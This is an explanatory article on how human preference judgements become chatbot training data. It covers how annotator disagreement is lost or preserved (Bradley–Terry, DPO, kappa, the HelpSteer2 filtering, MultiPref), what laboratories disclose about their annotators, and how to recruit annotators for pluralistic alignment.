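# Disagreement in human preference data: who annotates, what their conflicts mean, and how to use them

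## How human preferences become training data

A preference dataset contains prompts, a language model's answers to them, and human judgements of which answer is better. Developers use such datasets in a late stage of building a chatbot. A model that has only learned to predict the next word can continue a text in many ways, and training on preference data steers it towards the continuations people like. The people who make the judgements, called annotators, are most often paid contractors or crowdworkers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it still unclear how to collect and use that feedback without bias, especially where the preferences are subjective.

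Because preferences are subjective, two careful people can read the same pair of answers and choose differently. The developer then has to decide what to record, and usually records one winner.

### From a prompt to a fine-tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers by hand. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, and the contractors then compared responses written by the model. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story about a bear who visits the beach and befriends a seal. For a prompt like this, the model writes four to nine candidate responses, and an annotator ranks them. A ranking of four stories yields six pairs and a ranking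 of nine yields 36, each of which enters the dataset as a winner and a loser.

OpenAI next trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score for a response to a prompt. In the final stage, the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to its training data. All the scores in this stage come from the reward model, so whatever it learned from the annotators now applies to every prompt.

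Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

### What the training does with a 60–40 split

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard link between scores and choices. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

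P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it. Solving the formula for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −ln P(winner preferred to loser), averaged over all pairs.

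Suppose ten annotators compare two of the bear stories and six prefer A. If the dataset keeps all ten judgements, the loss is lowest where the formula returns 60%, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A wider gap would fit the six judgements for A slightly better but the other four much worse. If the dataset instead merges the ten into a majority label, it records only that A beat B. Widening the gap then always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it.

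| Gap (rA − rB) | Predicted share preferring A | Loss, all ten judgements kept | Loss, majority label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.01 | 0.01 |

In practice, the reward gap stays finite because training ends after a limited number of passes and the same weights score every item, so fitting other items limits the gap. The shared weights also help when only one annotator labels each item, as was the case for most of OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons because of cost. If annotators are assigned to items at random, responses like A will win about six in ten comparisons across many similar prompts, and the reward model can still settle on a gap near 0.41. The dataset preserves this overall proportion but doesn't show which items annotators would have disagreed on.

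Majority voting doesn't preserve the proportion of people who prefer each response. If 60% of a population prefers A and 40% prefers B, a panel of five picks A 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 picks A about 98% of the time. A developer who pays for more judgements per item and then merges them by vote gets a less accurate record of the split than one who collects a single judgement per item, which would favour A about 60% of the time.

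The size of the gap matters because the last stage of training amplifies it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result that, for the best model attainable under the drift penalty, the odds of writing A over B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the accurate gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so a model that was equally likely to write either story now writes A 98% of the time it writes one of the two. Even a perfectly accurate reward model therefore does not yield a chatbot that answers 60–40. At the same β, an inflated gap of 2 multiplies the odds by nearly half a billion.

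Rafailov and colleagues then read the result backwards. If scores determine the best model, a model's own probabilities imply scores. The implied score of a response is β times the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is the same for both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise on the chatbot directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training. For disagreement it changes little. The Bradley–Terry formula is still inside, and a majority label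 now pushes on the chatbot's own odds, again without limit. (Some training methods do keep the split; they come later.)

### Kappa and the gold label

The practice of recording one winner is older than chatbots. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe the tradition behind it, in which researchers have people label a modest set of examples, treat the labels as a "gold standard", and train and test programs against them. This is sensible for many tasks. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, lists questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. If an annotator answers "Milan" to the second question, that is a mistake, and a vote among annotators removes it.

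Researchers judged a gold standard by how often annotators agreed. Raw percentages mislead, though, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the agreement achievable beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, so by chance they would both choose "statement" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and "request" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The correction for chance is larger when the categories are skewed.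 If 95% of utterances are statements, two annotators labelling at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

The field read a low kappa as a defect in the data. If annotators are inconsistent, Artstein and Poesio write, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. They call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", and conventions differ between fields. Computational linguists borrowed theirs from content analysis, where a kappa above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Medical researchers are more lenient and often accept 0.4.

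Preference data look poor by the stricter convention. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement on a choice between two responses is 50%. Ouyang and colleagues still called this agreement quite high for such a complex task.

Agreement can be low even when annotators make no mistakes. If a population splits 60–40 on every item, two error-free annotators drawn from it will both prefer the favourite 36% of the time and both prefer the other response 16% of the time. They agree 52% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.04. Careless clicking would produce nearly the same number. Kappa was a fair test of quality for tasks with a correct answer, because disagreement there had to come from annotator error or a bad annotation scheme. On tasks without a correct answer, sound data can score as low as bad data.

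Agreement between annotators is a weak guide to how well a program will learn from their labels. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which programs learned successfully from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but had trouble with highly consistent labels when the few disagreements followed one. Differences of taste or conviction are likely to follow a pattern.

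Projects commonly responded to low agreement by writing longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that stricter guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to make choices they did not believe in. One set of guidelines, which took more than a year to develop, required annotators to treat geographical relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counted as evidence that she was in the capital.

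Cost also encouraged projects to collect few labels per item. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes expert annotation as slow and costly, and notes that projects often had too few annotators to capture the range of opinion. According to Aroyo and Welty, a single person often labelled more than 90% of the examples in a dataset, with a small overlap between annotators for measuring agreement. Three judgements per item cost three times as much as one, and if every item has one right answer, the extra two only slightly reduce the risk of mistakes.

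### Three assumptions in the pipeline

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out what the pipeline takes for granted (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above):

1. Each person has a preference about the responses.
2. The annotation task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, merging their judgements recovers the truth.

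They grant that this is a reasonable approximation for many items. It holds when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. It plausibly holds for a comparison between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one.

Combining annotators' responses into one label assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that the preferences can be merged. Each assumption can fail. Someone asked to rate a routine greeting may have no preference but still has to choose an answer. Others may have firm preferences but interpret the task differently, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Even people who understand the question identically and hold settled views may disagree, and value-laden items often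 have no single correct answer for a vote to recover. Most research on disagreement has challenged the assumption about merging. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the other two should be addressed first, because a rule for combining preferences is of little use on responses that are not preferences.

The 60–40 item shows why the order matters. Six votes in ten for A could come from a population in which 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, from one in which everyone wavers and would choose A 60% of the time, or from one in which one person in five prefers A and the rest have no preference and choose at random. All three fit a gap of 0.41. A majority label overrules someone's settled view only in the first population. Distinguishing the three requires evidence beyond one round of voting, such as asking the same people again.

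### From noise to signal to a value in itself

In 2015, Aroyo and Welty argued against the gold label, concluding that disagreement "is not noise but signal". They asked crowdworkers, typically 15 per sentence, which relation a sentence from a medical text expressed between two marked terms. Everyone chose the same relation for a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. But the crowd split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence reporting that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War. The spread of answers measured how clearly each sentence expressed a relation, information that a single label would have lost.

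They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which is far too broad a claim for their sentences to support. The vagueness of a sentence about DDT doesn't make the capital of Italy a relative matter. Their own method also allowed that workers could be wrong. It flagged those who persistently disagreed with the crowd and had no like-minded colleagues, and they reported that it caught low-quality workers with better than 90% effectiveness.

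In 2022, Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. She chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all be right, when often several answers are acceptable. She asked researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to change how they train and test models. She found that most papers proposing new ways to learn from variation still scored the results against a single gold label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) is more cautious and argues that the right way to handle disagreement depends on the task. It treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise to be fixed, and disagreement from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal to be kept. It recommends that researchers work out where their task falls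 between the two before choosing a method.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that a preference dataset should preserve legitimate variation because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not any score improves. This is a moral position, and they offer no new experiments for it. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. Calling disagreement a signal, by contrast, still treats it as a means to a better model, so a developer could drop it if keeping it didn't improve performance. Xu and colleagues accept that preserving variation takes more money and computation, and that separating real variation from error remains difficult. They also accept that some conflicts must be resolved. Their model for these cases is the recorded dissent in a court, where the ruling is binding but the minority's reasons stay on file. According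 to them, the major public preference datasets keep no record of dissent, because they contain either one annotator's judgement per item or a single merged label.

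## Auditing a dataset: who annotated it and what was thrown away

Two public preference datasets do keep a record of dissent, although neither did when it first came out: HelpSteer2, from the chip-maker NVIDIA, and MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI. Anyone who wants to know what a dataset can reveal about disagreement needs answers to five questions:

1. Who were the annotators, and how did the developer find and select them?
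2. What instructions did they follow?
3. How many people judged each item?
4. Which items, judgements or annotators did the developer remove?
5. Does the published data keep each person's judgement, or only a merged one?

The table below applies these questions to four datasets. Most answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT data and the helpful–harmless data that Anthropic released in 2022 come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' own documentation. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's dataset, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiPref.

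| | InstructGPT | Anthropic helpful–harmless | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, screened for agreement with the researchers | US crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, with no test of agreement | About 1,000 US crowdworkers from Scale AI | 189 fluent English speakers from Prolific |
| Instructions | Rank four to nine responses, putting helpfulness first | Chat with the model and pick the better reply, or the more harmful one when trying to provoke it | Score each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities | Pick the better response or call a tie; say if it is slightly or significantly better |
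| Judgements per item | Mostly one | One | Three to five | Four |
| Removed | Ties | The weakest preferences | About half of all judgements and a tenth of the items | Zhang and colleagues report no exclusions |
| Individual judgements public? | No data published | A winner and a loser per pair, without the strength of preference | Not at first; released later | Not at first; released later |

Developers can lose disagreement when they hire annotators, before any labelling begins. OpenAI's hiring test measured how far candidates agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which responses were better, so candidates who disagreed were less likely to be hired. Anthropic hoped for a diversity of views and did not filter workers on agreement, though it favoured the most prolific. Both pools were still narrow. Chalkidis puts them at 30 to 40 people. Three-quarters of OpenAI's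 contractors were under 35, 90% had a degree, 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American. Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States, 68% were white and over 70% had a degree. These percentages describe each pool as a whole, so nobody can use them to check whether, for example, older annotators preferred different answers.

Instructions can remove disagreement too, as Aroyo and Welty found with strict guidelines. One worked example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" earns the top helpfulness score of 4, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" earns 3. An annotator who likes full sentences learns from this to mark them down, so the resulting judgement is partly NVIDIA's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead told its annotators, 3,603 people in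 five countries, to give their own opinions and ignore any outside standard. Their disagreements are therefore about the responses, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators may disagree only because they read the guidelines differently.

### How HelpSteer2 lost its disagreements and got them back

NVIDIA wanted HelpSteer2 to be a small dataset, clean enough to train a good reward model. Its predecessor, HelpSteer, had used one annotator per response. For HelpSteer2, three people scored each response, and two more were added when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness initially looked poor by the usual standard, with a weighted kappa of 0.465. This version of kappa penalises large gaps between scores more heavily than small ones.

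NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, then raised the figure by clarifying how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions, and by keeping only the three scores closest together. Scale AI also had at least two people review every annotation, and it removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, NVIDIA dropped the items whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of them, and kappa reached 0.791. By then, the two companies had discarded about half of all the annotations. The June 2024 release contained 10,681 prompts with two responses each and, as Xu and colleagues note, only average scores.

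Some of these steps probably removed mistakes, as clearer guidelines and a second check usually do. But keeping only the closest three scores raises agreement regardless of what the scores mean. If five annotators score a blunt answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the closest three are the 4s. The item then passes the filter for spread and enters the dataset as a unanimous 4, with no record of the two people who found the answer nearly useless. Even if all five had chosen between 1 and 4 by tossing a coin, the trimmed scores would agree perfectly, because at least three of any five such scores must match. Removing annotators who often disagree with others has a similar flaw, since it removes people with a consistent minority taste along with careless ones.

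Wang, Dong and colleagues knew that annotators can differ out of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The same model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data, which has about 15 times as many comparisons. This is good evidence that HelpSteer2 was useful but much weaker evidence that the filtering was the reason, because the responses also came from newer models and several people judged each one. RewardBench also has one response marked as correct for every prompt, so a reward model gets no credit for reflecting disagreement among annotators.

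In October 2024 NVIDIA added a second layer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published direct comparisons of the response pairs on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators had to take a side unless neither response was valid. NVIDIA again kept the closest three judgements, averaged them and rounded to a whole number, and then excluded two kinds of item:

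- Judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which still lie four points apart. About 10% of items failed in this way.
- Judgements of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero. Another 22% of items ended at zero.

In the second example, annotators favored one response by two votes to one. Averaging turned this mild majority into no preference, so NVIDIA dropped the item. After both exclusions, 7,118 pairs remained and kappa had risen from 0.489 to 0.878.

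Zhang and colleagues, whose team included several of HelpSteer2's creators, later released the individual judgements for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They also restored the items that NVIDIA had excluded for high disagreement, which brought HelpSteer2 to about 12,000 pairs. With these included, annotators preferred opposite responses on 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By their analysis, most of these splits came from taste or unclear prompts, and relatively few from error alone. Kappa for the HelpSteer2 preferences was 0.389, a figure nobody could have calculated from the first release alone. It isn't strictly comparable with the first release's 0.791, which measures agreement on the scores themselves rather than on the gaps between them.

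NVIDIA still trimmed annotations for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Three to five annotators again judged each item, and the overall preference is the rounded average of the three who agreed most.

### What the laboratories disclose

Auditors can inspect public datasets this way, but the data behind commercial chatbots are mostly private, so an auditor depends on what the developers write about them. Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the documentation of six model families, from InstructGPT in 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025. The questions included who chose the objectives, how the developer hired and trained annotators, what it filtered out and whether it published the data. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given high-quality information, and only in early projects. He found the following about the annotators themselves.

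| Models | Fullest account of the annotators | Latest documentation surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 2022: hiring, screening, backgrounds, full guidelines | GPT-5, August 2025: nothing |
| Anthropic's Claude | 2022: hiring, selection, backgrounds, parts of the guidelines | Claude 4, May 2025: outside platforms manage the workers |
| Google's Gemini | 2023: diversity considered in "certain" data projects | Gemini 2.5, March 2025: nothing |
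| Meta's Llama | 2023: entry tests, but no numbers or backgrounds | Llama 4, April 2025: vendors supply human data |
| Google's Gemma | None | Gemma 3, March 2025: nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | None | Qwen 3, May 2025: nothing |

The most recent papers to report annotators' backgrounds are therefore from 2022. In 2023, Meta described the tests it used to select annotators, but these may have applied only to the people who wrote example answers. Chalkidis could not find out how the developers of GPT-5 and Claude 4 used human judgements in training, or whether they used any.

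He suggests several reasons: commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and tool use, a lack of anything new to report, and the replacement of human judgements by AI-generated ones. The documents are not enough to determine which of these is right. But he cites journalists who reported in 2023 and 2024 that companies were outsourcing this kind of work, mainly to the Global South, so people were still doing it while official accounts of them became scarce.

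One limit of the survey is that a single person did all the grading. Chalkidis also left out DeepSeek, Kimi and OLMo, and he covered no model released after August 2025, so his findings don't establish what developers disclose about their newest systems. He also didn't ask how many people judged each item. Without that number, readers could learn little about how often annotators disagreed, even from a full description of who they were.

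### When rules and models do the judging

Developers increasingly train on judgements made by models instead of people. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, the company writes a list of principles and prompts a model to produce responses that follow them. It then trains a model by contrasting these responses with ones written without the principles. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a human annotator. According to Chalkidis, Meta acknowledged that most of its training data for Llama 3 came from models.

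Such data still depend on someone's choice of people, but the choice now lies with whoever wrote the rules and whoever trained the judge.

Written rules are in one respect easier to audit than a pool of annotators, because a critic can read a principle and object to it but can't read the tastes of 40 contractors. Anthropic presented its constitution as a way to replace the values implicit in human feedback with explicit ones. But principles conflict, and Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which should take priority. The principles also come from a narrow group of people. All six families build in some form on the aims of being helpful, harmless and honest, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 and, by their own account, chose partly for being "simple and memorable". A partial exception is an experiment Anthropic took part in, in which about 1,000 American adults contributed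 to a constitution. Chalkidis thinks it was most likely the source of a principle on disability rights that Anthropic added for Claude 3.

An LLM judge reflects people's preferences indirectly, because it learned what counts as a better response from earlier data, often from earlier annotators. Developers already reuse human judgements in this way. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 partly on Anthropic's published comparisons, so the preferences of a few dozen American crowdworkers helped to shape another company's chatbot. NVIDIA also used Anthropic's data in building HelpSteer2. About 29% of the dataset's prompts are multi-turn conversations, in which a model wrote the assistant's earlier replies. NVIDIA generated 16 candidates for each of these replies and chose among them partly with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. HelpSteer2's annotators then judged the last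 reply in conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had indirectly helped to select.

An audit of machine-labelled data therefore needs to establish which model did the labelling, what instructions it was given and whose judgements it was trained on. For a commercial model, the last question usually has no public answer, for the reasons above. Disagreement is also harder to find in such data, because a judge that compares each pair once gives only one verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed. Running the same judge many times would show how much its verdicts vary, but there is no reason to expect that variation to match the spread of opinion in a population.

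### What a dataset needs to record

Xu and colleagues repeat Plank's request to publish every annotator's judgements, and also ask developers to collect information about the annotators. To recover the disagreement in a dataset, a researcher needs each original judgement from before any averaging, and four other fields.

The most important field is an identifier for the annotator, which can be a random number. Suppose five people split three to two on each of two items. With identifiers, an auditor can tell whether the same two people were in the minority both times, which the votes alone don't show. Over many items, that pattern separates a group with its own consistent preferences from people whose choices vary. In MultiPref, each annotator judged about 225 pairs, which is enough to look for such patterns.

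Background data, such as age, education and country, let a researcher compare the annotator pool with the target population and see which groups disagree.

It is useful to know both when a judgement was made and how long it took. The date shows which version of the guidelines applied, since both OpenAI and NVIDIA refined theirs during collection. The duration may show how strong the preference was, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a training method that uses response times this way and, on simulated choices, recovered the sizes of preferences better than the standard Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated annotators differed in speed, raw response times became a worse guide to strength, and the remedy was to compare times only within groups, such as a single annotator's judgements. Durations are therefore much less useful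 without identifiers. Because the simulations assumed a link between speed and strength, they show that the method can exploit such a link, but not how reliable the link is among paid annotators.

The last field is the annotator's reason. A reason can reveal a misreading or explain a considered minority view, although Xu and colleagues caution that it doesn't fully resolve which one lies behind a judgement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published written reasons with their comparisons, but their results don't suggest that using them produces a better reward model. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one trained on the verdict alone.

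Cost is a fair objection to collecting more data, especially annotators' reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. If a reason takes two minutes to write, three reasons for each of 10,000 pairs would take 1,000 hours and cost $28,000 to $90,000 at those rates. Cost matters much less when the judgements already exist and only need to be published. NVIDIA had collected about twice as many annotations as it first used, and keeping the rest would have cost it little more than storage.

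Agreeing to score chatbot answers for pay does not mean agreeing to a public record of one's views on religion or abortion. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, annotators had to skip prompts containing names, addresses or other personal information, which protects the people mentioned in the prompts but not the annotators. A developer that plans to release individual judgements should ask annotators for permission at recruitment, since it may be unable to reach them later.

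Even with consent and random identifiers, background data can reveal who the annotators are. If a developer with 189 annotators, as many as MultiPref had, published six age bands, three genders, four levels of education and ten regions, there would be 720 possible combinations. If each were equally likely, about three-quarters of the annotators would be the only person with their combination, and anyone who knew those four facts about one of them could find every judgement that person had made. Real pools cluster, so the share would be lower, but those still identifiable would be from groups with few members in the pool, whose disagreements are the hardest to find elsewhere. Two age bands, three genders and two levels of education make only 12 combinations, with about 16 people in each on average. The developer can publish these coarse categories and share the detailed ones, along with the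 written reasons, only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

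## Deciding whom the data should represent and recruiting them

Whom a developer should recruit depends on what the dataset is for. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its hate-speech policy has already decided what counts as hateful, so it needs annotators who will apply that decision consistently. A researcher who wants to know what the public finds hateful needs annotators who will report their own opinions, so who they are matters much more. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the company's approach prescriptive annotation and the researcher's descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

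### One rule or many opinions

Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.78. The third had only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15. The definition alone did not give these annotators a common rule, and they seem to have relied on their own views.

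A developer who writes brief instructions and then takes majority votes can therefore end up with data that neither follow one rule nor accurately describe anyone's opinions. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) found this confusion in work on preference data. An early OpenAI paper on summarisation described judging summaries as subjective but discussed disagreement as noise on the same page. When Google collected data for its chatbot LaMDA, it defined safety by its own AI principles but also told annotators to use their common sense. Anthropic was more consistent and mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

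Prescriptive annotation is right when a model has to apply one policy to everybody. The guidelines supply a correct answer, so kappa is again a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. The annotators' backgrounds matter less than the views of whoever wrote the rule, although Röttger and colleagues still advise a diverse pool because no guidelines cover every case. Descriptive annotation is right when the model should learn the differences between people. One project can use both. Checking whether an answer misstates a drug dose requires a rule and someone competent to apply it, while judging whether the answer breaks bad news kindly requires people's own opinions.

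### Three aims for the model

Once a developer has collected people's own opinions, the model can use them in at least three ways, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) names. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people accept as reasonable in public debate.) The table's example, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, comes from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). In this hypothetical city, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep the present access for cars.

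| Aim | What the model does | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all three positions | Every reasonable view, however rare |
| Steerable pluralism | Argues from a perspective the user names, such as the needs of people with limited mobility | Enough judgements from people who hold each perspective |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | The share of the population behind each view |

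These aims call for different recruitment. Overton pluralism needs at least one person who holds each view. A random sample of 149 people has a 95% chance of including someone with a view that 2% of the population holds, but it would give a very poor estimate of that share. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable, which is a prescriptive judgement even when the rest of the dataset is descriptive. Steerable pluralism may justify recruiting far more people from a small group than its share of the population warrants. Distributional pluralism needs a sample that matches the population, or one that the developer can adjust to match it. This aim suits a model that forecasts survey results better than it suits a chatbot, because a chatbot user who asks once would get one answer drawn at random.

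Researchers disagree about whether personalisation belongs on this list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism in which the model is steered to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, because a model that predicts one person's preferences well may still represent a population badly. For the same reason, they insist that an aim is incomplete until the developer names the population the model should represent. If 80% of one half of a country and 20% of the other half prefer an answer, a model that swaps the two percentages still matches the national figure of 50% but is wrong about both halves.

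### Users, citizens, people affected and experts

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that helps landlords write to their tenants. Its users are landlords, who may like firm letters. The tenants never use the product, but the letters affect them. Citizens in general have an interest in how landlords treat tenants, and housing lawyers know which letters are legal. Preference data from each of these groups would train a different chatbot.

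Users are the easiest to reach, and a company has a commercial reason to please them. But the users who volunteer judgements may be unusual, and so may their questions. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare language models, often on coding and similar tasks. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from a much wider range of backgrounds, and OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower with them than on Chatbot Arena. PRISM participants were also encouraged to discuss controversial subjects, so the difference in rankings may be due to the conversations rather than to who was judging.

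People affected by a model's output can know things that others don't. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists. A representative sample of the public would have included hardly any women journalists.

Experts are the natural choice for questions with checkable answers, but on matters of judgement they can differ sharply from the public. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had in-house safety experts and a diverse crowd of Americans judge the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts' label was "unsafe" on 30%, and only the crowd's was on 4%. The experts may have recognised dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have been applying company policy, since they also write the guidelines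 for such work. Part of the gap may also come from majority voting, which labels a conversation "safe" even if 45 of 104 people call it unsafe.

For the landlords' chatbot, I would ask lawyers whether a letter is legal and ask landlords and tenants, separately, whether it is fair. Combining the landlords' and tenants' answers would hide the conflict that the company most needs to know about. A general-purpose chatbot has no single target population, so its developer has to choose whom to ask for each kind of question.

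### Representation and the right to decide

Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative sample of a country's adults and finds that 60% want its chatbot to decline questions about abortion. This doesn't give the developer the authority to impose the refusal on the other 40%, who had no chance to argue against it and can't vote the developer out. The developer also chose the question and is free to ignore the answer. Legitimacy depends on who decides, by what procedure, and whether anyone can challenge the decision, so an elected legislature can legitimately pass a law that most people dislike.

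Kirk and colleagues concede that participation in PRISM "remains thin", because the people whose feedback makes these models work don't usually share in the profits. They add that people can be asked for their views without being heard. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) go further. They agree with the philosopher Iason Gabriel that choosing principles for AI is a political problem that calls for a fair and democratic process, and they want regulators to oversee the companies that now make that choice.

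Their evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for (49%), and they meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. The answers were brief and unprompted, so people who left out a value were not necessarily against it. Two people coding the same answers also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Better sampling would give a more accurate measure of such conflicts, but someone would still have to settle them.

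A good sample adds some legitimacy if the developer publishes the results, because everyone can then see when the developer has overruled the people it asked. If the process never reached some of the people affected, a fair voting rule cannot correct for that.

### How PRISM and DICES recruited

PRISM and DICES, both from 2023, recruited participants more carefully than was usual at the time. PRISM recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and paid £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. In the UK and the US, it used samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. These samples were still skewed compared with recent census figures, and PRISM could correct this only in part. Outside those two countries, Prolific's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America, so PRISM ran 33 separate national studies with quotas to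 keep the countries with the most workers from dominating.

The participants were born in 75 countries, but white, Western and educated people were over-represented, and everyone spoke English. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale count only one African and two South American countries in the sample.

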